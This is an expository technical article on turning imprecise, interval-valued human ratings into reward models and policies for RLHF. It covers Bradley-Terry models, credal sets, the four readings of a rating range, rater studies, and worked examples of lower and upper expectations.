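# Learning reward functions from set-valued and interval human ratings

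## How ratings become rewards and rewards become policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Raters score or compare answers, a statistical procedure fits a reward function to their judgements, and further training moves the system towards answers that the function scores highly. Raters normally have to give definite judgements. A smaller and more scattered literature deals with raters who can honestly give only a range of scores or a set of acceptable answers.

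Suppose a user's electric kettle has stopped working and an assistant advises sending it back to the shop for a free repair. A rater has to score this advice from 0 to 10. The advice deserves an 8 if the kettle is still under guarantee, but a 4 if the guarantee has run out, because the user will then probably pay postage for nothing. The user never mentioned when they bought the kettle, so the rater's honest answer would be "somewhere between 4 and 8". The form accepts only one number, so the rater enters 6. Another rater also enters 6 for a plainly middling answer to a different question, and the two scores are identical in the dataset.

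### States, outcomes and expected utility

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book on the foundations of statistics set out axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. As Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain, the theory starts from states and outcomes. A state is one way the facts unknown to the decision-maker could be. An outcome (Savage wrote "consequence") is what results from an action in a given state. An action is then a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Their illustration is a race between three horses, where the states are the possible winners and a bet on horse A is the function that returns 100 dollars if A wins and nothing otherwise. The race may already be over. The theory applies unchanged as long as the bettor does not know the result, and the kettle's guarantee is an uncertainty of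 just this kind: the date is on a receipt that neither the rater nor the assistant has seen. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "state" differently, for the situation that the system observes, such as the user's question.)

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply the same scheme to customer service, where companies already deploy AI agents. A customer wants a refund for a defective product, and the retailer can give the refund at once, refuse it, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The states combine the item's price, its working condition and the customer's honesty. The outcomes record the retailer's cash flow and whether the decision followed its returns policy.

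To compare actions one needs a utility, a number that says how good an outcome is for the person whose judgement counts. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility:

$$\nu(x)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(x(s))$$

Here $x(s)$ is the outcome of action $x$ in state $s$, $u$ gives the utility of that outcome, and $p(s)$ is the probability the decision-maker assigns to $s$. For example, the assistant's second possible answer could tell the user to buy a spare part and mend the kettle at home. This advice wastes some money if the shop would have mended it for free, and is sensible otherwise.

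| Advice | Under guarantee | Guarantee expired |
|---|---|---|
| Send the kettle back | 8 | 4 |
| Buy a spare part | 5 | 7 |

If the guarantee is 75% likely to be valid, sending the kettle back has expected utility 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, against 5.5 for the spare part. If the probability is 25%, sending it back is worth 5 and the spare part is worth 6.5. At 50%, both are worth 6. So the rater who entered a 6 for sending the kettle back has in effect guessed that the guarantee is 50% likely to be valid, and a different guess would have made one answer look better than the other.

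A single score thus mixes the rater's beliefs about the facts with the rater's values. Benavoli and colleagues, whose robot learns from a person's choices, fit $\nu$ directly and do not require it to separate into a probability and a utility. This practice is common in machine learning and works well enough when the rater's beliefs are good, but it cannot recover the utilities when the rater was guessing.

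### From judgements to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe that made the method standard. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples in the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second, and another 31,000 prompts in the third. Current recipes have many more rounds and include training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

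A reward model is needed because the last step generates far more answers than people could score as they appear. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add that people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently, which is one reason developers have preferred to ask for comparisons.

Both ratings and comparisons are in use. On the simplest rating form, the rater gives one score from 1 to 5. When a dataset has ratings of several answers to the same prompt, its users often convert them into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Raters comparing answers may also report how strongly they prefer one. Lambert's example is an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The even number of points rules out ties, and the training step reduced the response to a binary signal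 anyway. Some of the information raters could give about their own doubts is therefore lost before it can be used in training.

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer $i$ has a score $r_i$ and that the probability of a rater preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

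Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and tune it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a two-point lead, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if the rater chose the other.

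Ratings can also train a reward model directly, without first being converted into comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses exactly one label, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", for each whole run of a simulated robot and treats the labels as ordered categories. Its method matched or beat earlier rating-based and comparison-based methods on standard robotics benchmarks, with both human and simulated ratings.

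### From a reward model to a policy

A policy is the rule by which an AI system picks its actions or answers. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Simply maximising the learned reward is risky because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes what typically happens as training moves the policy further from its starting point. The learned reward keeps rising, but the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stands in for the truth, rises at first and then falls.

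Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy agree and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives the two kettle answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the trained policy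 chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it does so 98% of the time, even if the one-point lead came from a rater's guess about a guarantee.

### What the usual form takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer one true score and treats disagreement between raters as noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies this score as the stable target that the standard estimator assumes. Ratings are certainly noisy, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, even after screening. But they also cite psychological research in which people construct preferences while answering, so the form of the question partly shapes the reply. The model also cannot distinguish a pair of answers that everyone finds equally good from a pair that splits raters because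 they guessed differently about the facts, since the answers in each pair receive nearly equal scores.

Having the reward model return a spread of scores also doesn't help much if each rater still supplies only one. *Z-Reward* (2026), a method for judging generated images, learns a distribution over scores, but annotators usually give each image a single score. The spread is a useful training signal, but it has to come from the model's own probabilities and from constraints on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, rather than from the raters.

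The usual form also requires a rater who always has a preference. Savage's first axiom similarly requires that any two actions be comparable. Pawitan and Lee concede that people may have no explicit preference between actions they have thought little about, though Savage advised against a theory that allowed for such gaps. Much of the data used for language models is collected in a way that enforces the axiom by design, since the annotator must pick one of the answers on the screen.

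A less visible requirement is that each state must have one known outcome. If the kettle's guarantee has expired, the shop may refuse to repair it, charge for the repair, or mend it free of charge as a goodwill gesture. Savage's framework allows the states to be described more finely until each one fixes the outcome, so that "expired guarantee, generous shop" becomes its own state. This is always possible, but it requires a probability for the shop's generosity, about which the rater knows no more than before. The alternative is a set-valued mapping, which gives a set of possible outcomes for each state without assigning them probabilities.

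### Credal sets

A credal set replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions, all of which the evidence allows. The term is the philosopher Isaac Levi's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Many authors require the set to be closed and convex, which means it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. An action has a range of expected utilities, whose ends are its lower and upper expectations. If the rater will say only that the kettle's guarantee is between 40% and 80% likely to be valid, sending the kettle back is worth between 5.6 and 7.2, the spare part is worth between 5.4 and 6.2, and either could be the better advice.

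In the lecture slides *Imprecise probability foundations*, Quaeghebeur (2026) shows how such a set can arise from data. In the example, the effectiveness of two treatments depends on blood group, and a sample of eight people indicates how common each group is. With an expensive test that identifies every group, the treatments' expected effectiveness is 0.45 and 0.4625, so the second is better. A cheaper test cannot tell group A from group B and returns "A or B" for five of the eight people. The share of group A could then be anything from zero to five eighths, and the expected effectiveness of each treatment could be anything from 0.425 to 0.4875. The cheaper test's results are all correct, but they no longer show which treatment is better. Similarly, a rater who reports a set can be correct without giving enough information to rank the options.

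### A chain studied in pieces

Learning a policy from set-valued ratings requires interpreting the ratings as constraints, fitting rewards that satisfy them, and training a policy whose value is known only within bounds. Researchers have worked on all three steps, but mostly separately.

Work on interpreting imprecise reports is perhaps the most advanced. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) starts with annotations that are consistent with several label distributions and derives from them a credal set and a range of expected losses for any predictor. The method uses both ends of the range rather than training on the worst case alone. However, it predicts labels, and no policy acts on the result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that people judge what they believe an AI system did. It studies how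 to infer the true value of the behaviour by modelling those beliefs.

Among recent work, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete chain from ratings to policies. Raters may declare two courses of behaviour incomparable, a response that practitioners often discard. The method learns a reward with several components from these labels and passes it to existing multi-objective algorithms. Drago and colleagues distinguish raters who lack the information to choose from raters who see a real conflict between goals, such as speed and safety in driving, and they model the conflict. Their method only partly fits the kettle case, in which the rater has one goal but is missing a fact.

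Work on choosing policies tends to take the uncertainty as given. In the standard robust approach to RLHF, the developer chooses a set of plausible reward models around the learned one and judges a policy by the worst case in that set, without asking whether the raters' own doubts would have produced it. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) plan using lower expectations over a set of environment models. The learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) does have to learn the credal set from experience, but it knows the reward of every outcome in advance, which an interval rating leaves uncertain.

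The separation has exceptions. Kaufmann and colleagues mention older studies, including work by Regan and Boutilier from 2009 and 2011, that recover a reward function by asking a reliable respondent direct questions. But as of December 2026, no published system appears to train a policy from people's interval ratings. The existing methods can't simply be combined, because a credal set over labels is a different mathematical object from a set of reward functions. A policy trained against a set of reward functions reflects the raters' uncertainty only if someone has shown how to derive that set from the credal set.

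## What a rater means by a set or an interval

The rater scored the kettle advice "4 to 8" because they didn't know the date of purchase. Other raters could report the same range for different reasons, and a developer who trains on the range has to know which reason applied.

### Four readings of "4 to 8"

The original case fits the bounds reading, in which a single score is correct and the rater knows only the limits it lies within. The correct score here is 8 or 4, depending on the guarantee.

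Now suppose the assistant's advice is sound but leaves out how to post the kettle. It deserves an 8 if the score covers only the recommendation and a 4 if it also covers the missing instructions, and the rating guidelines don't specify which. A rater who knows every fact can still find both scores correct, along with those in between. On this acceptable-set reading, the range is the rater's judgement, and there is no single correct score within it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for such items, where the criteria have several valid interpretations and a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

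A rater may also know that the shop will send the same advice to thousands of customers. The advice deserves an 8 for customers whose guarantee is valid and less for the others. On the spread reading, the range describes how the score varies across these customers.

Finally, on the incomparability reading, a rater may see that the advice saves the user money but leaves them without a kettle for three weeks. The rater would give it 8 for cost and 4 for convenience, but has no view on how much inconvenience the saving is worth.

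Couso and Dubois (2014) give the standard statement of the contrast between bounds and acceptable sets in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*. They call a set epistemic if it represents incomplete knowledge of one actual value, such as a range of possible birth dates for a president. They call it ontic if the set itself is the object of interest, such as the languages a person speaks. More information can shrink an epistemic set, whereas a full list of someone's languages is already a precise answer.

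The spread reading can fall on either side of this distinction. A rater who knows that the lowest score is 4 and the highest is 8 has given a precise description, like a day's minimum and maximum temperature. A rater who knows only that no customer's case falls outside those limits has given bounds on an unknown distribution. Incomparability fits neither side. The range resembles an ontic set because more facts would not shrink it, but the rater would accept neither 4 nor 8 as the correct overall score.

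| Reading of "4 to 8" | Effect of learning more facts | Another rater reports "5 to 7" | A model predicts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Can narrow the range to one score | Both can be right, and the score is then between 5 and 7 | May be right or wrong |
| Acceptable set | None | The raters disagree about 4 and 8 | Correct |
| Spread | Gives the score for one customer, and the variation remains | The raters disagree about how much cases differ | Right for some customers at most |
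| Incomparability | None | The raters see the conflict differently | No single score is right |

### What each reading does to the arithmetic

Suppose raters give "7 to 8" to four answers, "4 to 8" to three and "4 to 5" to another three. If the ranges are sets of acceptable scores, 7 is a correct score for exactly seven of the ten answers. If they are bounds on the correct score, between four and seven answers deserve 7 or more, because the three rated "4 to 8" may or may not.

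The readings differ even more on measures of variation. If all ten answers receive "4 to 8", the ten judgements are identical under an ontic analysis, so their variance is 0. On the bounds reading, the variance of the ten correct scores could be anything from 0, if they are all equal, to 4, if five are 4 and five are 8. For a single answer, the variance is 0 on the bounds reading, because the correct score is fixed, but on the spread reading the variance across customers could be anything up to 4.

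The effect of new information also depends on what the report means. If the report gives bounds and a check rules out scores below 6, it shrinks to "6 to 8". If it describes a spread across customers, an analyst who looks only at those for whom the advice scores at least 6 keeps an unknown share of them, anywhere from none to all. If it is a set of acceptable scores, an analyst who selects the answers for which only scores of 6 or more are correct has to drop the report, because it includes lower scores. Couso and Dubois give a separate conditioning rule for each case and warn that analysts can easily apply the wrong one, since the data look the same.

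Couso and Dubois object to avoiding the choice by spreading probability evenly over the range, an idea that goes back to Laplace, because the result depends on the scale of measurement. An even spread over 4 to 8 gives the score a 50% chance of exceeding 6. If utility is the square of the score, the same report becomes "16 to 64", and an even spread over that range gives utility a 58% chance of exceeding 36. These are the same event, and the report gives no reason to prefer either probability.

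The choice of reading does not always matter. *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic* (Schollmeyer, 2019) shows that both views lead to exactly the same results when the analysis concerns stochastic dominance. One group stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it has at least as large a share of scores above that threshold. A developer can't count on working with such a case.

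### Ways of asking

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning systems. It argues that comparing pairs of outputs, the usual method for language models, is a very limited way for people to express themselves. Its criteria for good feedback include expressiveness and cognitive ease, and the formats available to an unsure rater differ on both.

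The most direct format is a line on which the rater marks a range. *Insights from interval-valued ratings of consumer products* (Ellerby, Miles and colleagues) reports an initial test of DECSYS, open-source survey software that uses this format. Respondents draw an ellipse around part of the line, and its left and right edges become the ends of the interval. A very narrow ellipse works like an ordinary score, and one that covers the whole line amounts to "don't know". *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Ellerby and Wagner) describes such responses as a way to capture uncertainty, vagueness or range. This is convenient for respondents, but the developer receives only a width, which could reflect any of the three.

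Raters can tick every rating that could apply on an ordinary numbered scale, and they can leave gaps. The kettle rater can tick 4 and 8 and leave 5, 6 and 7 blank, which no interval can express. The wording of the instruction matters a good deal, because a rater told to "tick every score that is correct" should report an acceptable set, while one told to "tick every score that might turn out to be correct" should report bounds.

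Raters can also mark which answers are good enough instead of scoring each one. This suits questions with many right answers, although the marks don't show which acceptable answer is best.

A score plus a confidence rating is the easiest format to add to an existing form, but it doubles the number of responses. Confidence is different from width. Someone asked which numbers appear on a die can answer "1 to 6" with complete confidence. A rater who reports "6, low confidence" has not said whether the doubt extends down to 4 or to 1.

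Asking the rater whether they could settle on one number after learning every relevant fact about this user can separate some of the readings. A "yes" suggests bounds, and a "no" suggests an acceptable set or incomparability.

### How well people report ranges

Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested the ellipse format on 40 people, mostly from the university community, with a 63-item questionnaire. They used the first part to check whether people could use the format. Participants saw a chart of life expectancies for household animals, such as 20 to 30 years for a royal python, and reproduced eight of the ranges. The midpoints they drew correlated with the originals at 0.97 on average, and the widths at 0.89.

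The second part is more relevant to the four readings because it varied ignorance and spread separately. Participants saw five rows of seven marbles and estimated how many in each row were blue. At first six marbles in every row were hidden, then three, then none. In some sets the rows also differed from one another, so the right answer was a range even when every marble was visible. Interval widths grew in direct proportion to the visible differences between rows. They also grew with the number of hidden marbles, but only about four fifths as much as they should have. When a set had both hidden marbles and visible differences, the widths were smaller than the sum of the two effects.

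People thus reported a spread they could see quite accurately but understated how much they did not know. Earlier research on interval estimates repeatedly found the same overconfidence, which was worse when people gave the interval in one step than when the questionnaire broke the task into several. Some of the shortfall in the marble task may be reasonable, however, because the benchmark was the full range of possible counts, and participants who left out the extremes may have been reporting only the plausible ones. If each of six hidden marbles is equally likely to be blue or yellow, the chance that all six are the same colour is only about 3%. A developer who needs strict bounds should ask for them explicitly in the instructions.

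The third part tested doubts that came from the question itself. Participants rated how well common ("talkative"), rare ("garrulous") and invented ("brendacious") adjectives described them. Intervals were narrowest for the common words and widest for the invented ones, for which most participants circled the entire scale. But the intervals did not reveal ambiguity that participants had overlooked. One question asked about a 10% recycling rate that increases "by 50%", which could mean a rise to 15% or to 60%. Most people settled on one interpretation without noticing the other, and only a minority drew a range that covered both. An interval records only the doubts a rater is aware of, so two raters who give narrow ranges far apart may still have faced an ambiguous question.

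### Sets of ratings for AI output

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* studies automatic judges, which are language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually ask human raters to select one option per item, then choose the judge that agrees best with those ratings. The study compared this method with one that uses response sets, in which raters mark every option they consider correct. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

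Collecting more single-choice ratings would not solve the problem. If raters split evenly on whether a comment is toxic or harmless, half may believe it is toxic and half harmless, or all of them may find both labels defensible and pick one at random. The ratings look the same in either case. The paper proves more generally that, even if raters never make mistakes, their response sets can be recovered from single choices only if the form is "fully specified", which in effect means that it has a separate option for every combination a rater might endorse.

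A case study with online comments shows how much can depend on the missing information. The original raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a category for comments that were either not toxic or hard to call. The researchers varied an assumption about how often someone who chose this last category would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed this never happened, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human raters about which comments to filter 61% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 6% of the time. When they assumed it happened 40% of the time, Sonnet's agreement fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%. Nobody had asked the raters for their response sets, so the study can't show which model was the better judge.

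Response sets can also be ambiguous. A rater who ticks both "toxic" and "not toxic" may mean that both labels are fair, or that the comment's meaning depends on context the rater hasn't seen. In the first case the labels form an acceptable set, and a judge that always answers "toxic" is right. In the second they are a pair of bounds on the correct label, and the same judge may be wrong.

### Consistency and effort

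The case for simple formats is that people use them more reliably. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers who watched a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each three-second clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100, but participants were not told this.

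Participants with two options gave a clip the same label both times in 76% of cases. Participants with eleven options repeated their exact score in only 25% of cases, but came within one point in 58% and within two points in 78%. A wider tolerance makes chance agreement more likely, but two random scores from 0 to 10 lie within two points of each other only 40% of the time, while two random binary labels agree 50% of the time. The two formats therefore seem about equally reliable if scores within two points count as agreement. A person's 6 is often best understood as something like "4 to 8", even if the form accepts only a single number.

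The finer scale took almost no extra time. The average session lasted 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with binary labels, or about a sixth of a second more per clip with scores. It is less clear whether ranges are as quick to give. The Nottingham questionnaire took most people 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly half a minute per item, but its items required more thought than the robot clips, and the researchers left a direct comparison with other formats to future work. On average, their participants found the ellipses easy to use. In *A comparison of scale attributes between interval and semantic differential scales*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2019) found that respondents evaluated an interval scale much as they did a conventional scale between two opposite adjectives, and suggest that market researchers may be able to use the two interchangeably.

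A better form may also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations for the study of automatic judges, one rating per item on a fully specified form was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item on a form without enough options.

### Doubts about reported width

Raters may use width differently, so that a cautious person's "4 to 8" expresses the same doubt as a bolder person's "5 to 7". Raters already differ in how they use ordinary scores. Yu and colleagues compared every pair of participants within each group and found significantly different patterns of feedback in 84% of pairs with scores and 58% of pairs with binary labels.

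Their training experiment suggests that the problem is manageable. They trained a separate robot controller on each participant's feedback. Controllers trained on raw scores did slightly worse on average than those trained on binary labels. To adjust for how each person used the scale, they then applied a filter that sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. With this filter, controllers trained on scores averaged 4.2 points more reward than those trained on binary labels, on a task where the maximum was 14.

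A developer could adjust ranges in a similar way, using a few test items with known limits, such as the marbles. If a rater's widths on these items are typically 80% of what they should be, the developer can stretch that rater's "4.4 to 7.6" to "4 to 8". But someone who is overconfident about marbles may not be equally overconfident about guarantees.

Raters may also widen their ranges to avoid blame, since nobody can fault an answer of "0 to 10". The evidence of overconfidence suggests that ranges are too narrow instead, but the Nottingham participants received a flat £5 and had little reason to protect themselves. A contractor whose employer audits the ratings has more reason to. One remedy is to deduct one unit from a rater's bonus for each point of width, and 20 units for each point by which the correct score falls outside the range. Moving one end inwards then raises the expected bonus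 only while the chance that the correct score lies beyond that end is below 1 in 20. A rater who wants the largest expected bonus will therefore report a range with a 5% chance of error on each side. The scheme requires a correct score that somebody can eventually check, for instance after the user finds the receipt. It therefore works for bounds but not for acceptable sets or incomparability, where no such score exists.

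Rounding is a smaller problem, but the right correction again depends on how the range is read. If a rater rounds both ends to the nearest whole number, the "4" could stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5, and the "8" for anything from 7.5 to 8.5. A developer who wants bounds that are sure to contain the correct score should widen the range to 3.5 to 8.5. One who wants only scores that the rater would definitely accept should narrow it to 4.5 to 7.5. Other habits are harder to correct for. Some of the Nottingham participants marked just the centre of the scale for words that do not exist, and those responses look the same as a considered middling score.

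## Computing lower and upper expectations from sets of outcomes

A developer who reads a rater's range as bounds knows the lowest and highest score an answer could deserve in a given situation. Users are in different situations, and the developer may know roughly how common each one is. Averaging the lowest scores across situations, weighted by each situation's probability, gives the lower expectation, and averaging the highest scores the same way gives the upper expectation.

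### From probabilities to masses

The kettle rater gave a score of 4 for an expired guarantee, assuming that the shop would refuse the repair. Sending the kettle back would be worth 5 if the shop charged for the repair and 8 if it did the repair for free, and the rater doesn't know how likely the three outcomes are.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) reviews ways of handling such cases. The action becomes a set-valued mapping $f$, where $f(\omega)$ is the set of outcomes the action allows in state $\omega$.

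The probability $p(\omega)$ of a state then belongs to the set $f(\omega)$ as a whole, and states that lead to the same set add their probabilities together:

$$\mu_f(B)=\sum_{\omega:\,f(\omega)=B} p(\omega)$$

The result is a mass function, which assigns each set of outcomes a number from 0 to 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. If the guarantee is 75% likely to be valid, the single outcome "repaired under guarantee" has a mass of 0.75, and the set of three outcomes for an expired guarantee has a mass of 0.25. The 0.25 stays on the set because the rater has no information about how to divide it among the three outcomes.

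If the 0.25 is divided equally among the possible outcomes, the result depends on how someone lists them. A refusal would get one third of the 0.25, but if the list separates refusals by email from refusals by phone, refusals get half. Denœux illustrates the problem with a choice between four stocks in three economic scenarios. With equal weight on the scenarios, the fourth stock has the highest average payoff. If the first scenario is split into one version with life on Mars and one without, and all four scenarios get equal weight, the second stock has the highest average. Smets, who developed a variant of the theory, still defended equal division when a decision has to be made, because acting on a single probability distribution avoids any series of bets that is certain to lose.

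### The worst and best member of each set

The lower expectation counts each set at the utility of its worst member, and the upper expectation counts it at the utility of its best member:

$$\underline{E}(u)=\sum_{A}\mu(A)\min_{c\in A}u(c)\qquad\qquad \overline{E}(u)=\sum_{A}\mu(A)\max_{c\in A}u(c)$$

For sending the kettle back, the lower expectation is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 and the upper expectation is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 8. The original calculation, with a 75% chance of a valid guarantee, also gave the advice a value of 7, so that figure was a worst case. If every set has only one member, both formulas give the ordinary expected utility.

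When the evidence gives probabilities only for groups of states, the mass of each group moves to the set of all outcomes that its states could produce. Denœux works through a case with three states and three outcomes. The first state leads to outcome $c_1$, the second to $c_1$ or $c_2$, and the third to $c_2$ or $c_3$.

| States that remain possible | Mass | Outcomes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
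| First or second | 0.3 | $c_1$, $c_2$ |
| Second or third | 0.2 | $c_1$, $c_2$, $c_3$ |
| Third | 0.4 | $c_2$, $c_3$ |
| Any | 0.1 | $c_1$, $c_2$, $c_3$ |

Two rows leave all three outcomes possible, and their masses add up to 0.3. The final mass function assigns 0.3 to $\{c_1,c_2\}$, 0.4 to $\{c_2,c_3\}$ and 0.3 to the full set. Denœux does not assign utilities to these outcomes. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ have utilities 2, 5 and 10, the lower expectation is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.2, and the upper expectation is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.5.

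Lower and upper expectations can rank the same options differently. When Denœux applies them to the four stocks, with partly known probabilities for the scenarios, the first stock has a lower expectation of 29 and an upper expectation of 35.6, while the third has 2.8 and 49.7. The first stock ranks second by lower expectation and last by upper expectation.

### Outcomes with interval scores

So far each outcome has had one exact utility, but a rater may also be unsure how good an outcome is. If the rater gives outcome $c$ a range from $l(c)$ to $h(c)$, the lower expectation uses the smallest $l(c)$ in each set and the upper expectation uses the largest $h(c)$. Raising the utility of an outcome can never reduce an expected utility, so the smallest expectation occurs when every utility is at the bottom of its range.

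Suppose a user's headphones have stopped charging. The guarantee is still valid with probability 0.5, ran out within the past year with probability 0.3, and ran out earlier with probability 0.2. Reply A recommends a new cable, reply B recommends returning the headphones to the shop, and reply C only refers the user to the manufacturer's website. A rater scores each reply for each of the three guarantee states.

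| Reply | Valid (0.5) | Recently expired (0.3) | Expired earlier (0.2) | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new cable | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| B: send back | 8 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 0 to 6 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| C: website | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 | 4 |

For reply B, the lower expectation is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.6 and the upper expectation is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. Reply C is worse than reply A even if C deserves its highest scores and A its lowest. A has a slightly higher lower expectation than B but a much lower upper expectation, so the choice between them depends on the decision rule.

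The gap between B's lower and upper expectations is 3.8 points, and each state contributes its probability times the width of its range. The recently expired guarantee contributes 2.1 points, more than the other two states together. A developer who wants a narrower result would therefore gain most from finding out how shops treat guarantees that have just run out.

These bounds can be too wide if the rater knows how the outcomes compare. Suppose a free repair is worth between 4 and 8, a paid repair is worth between 3 and 7, and each is 50% likely. The formulas give 3.5 to 7.5. If the rater adds that a free repair is at least 2 points better than a paid one, the worst case becomes 5 for the free repair and 3 for the paid one, the best case becomes 8 and 6, and the expectation lies between 4 and 7. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*,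 develop a general method for using such comparisons. They keep every utility function that fits what a person has said about the order of the outcomes and the strength of some preferences, along with a credal set over the states. The expectation then ranges over all allowed pairs of a utility function and a probability distribution. They point out that most work on imprecise probabilities assumes the utilities are known exactly, and that this can lead to bad decisions just as false precision about probabilities can.

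### The link to credal sets

The credal set of a mass function contains every probability distribution obtained by dividing each set's mass among its members. Expected utility is smallest when each set's whole mass goes to its worst member and largest when it goes to its best member. The lower and upper expectations are therefore the exact minimum and maximum expected utility over the credal set, and computing them does not require searching through the distributions.

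In Denœux's example with utilities 2, 5 and 10, the worst division assigns a probability of 0.6 to $c_1$ and 0.4 to $c_2$, which gives an expected utility of 3.2. The best division assigns 0.3 to $c_2$ and 0.7 to $c_3$, which gives 8.5.

The same divisions put bounds on the probability of any event $A$. The lower bound is the belief in $A$ and the upper bound is its plausibility:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}\mu(B)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}\mu(B)$$

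The belief in $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside $A$, and the plausibility of $A$ is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For example, reply B certainly scores more than 6 if the guarantee is valid, might if it expired recently, and can't if it expired earlier. The belief that it scores more than 6 is 0.5, and the plausibility is 0.8. These functions come from Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, and the field is often called Dempster–Shafer theory.

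Belief and plausibility lead to another way of computing the expectations, the Choquet integral. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, start from a way of writing ordinary expected utility. Take the lowest possible utility, which is guaranteed, then add each further step up multiplied by the probability of getting past the previous level. Replacing probability with belief gives the lower expectation:

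$$\underline{E}(u)=x_1+(x_2-x_1)\,\mathrm{Bel}(u>x_1)+\dots+(x_n-x_{n-1})\,\mathrm{Bel}(u>x_{n-1})$$

Here $x_1<\dots<x_n$ are the possible utilities. With utilities 2, 5 and 10, the belief in getting more than 2 is 0.4 and the belief in getting more than 5 is 0, so the result is 2 + 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0 = 3.2, as before. Using plausibility instead gives 2 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 8.5.

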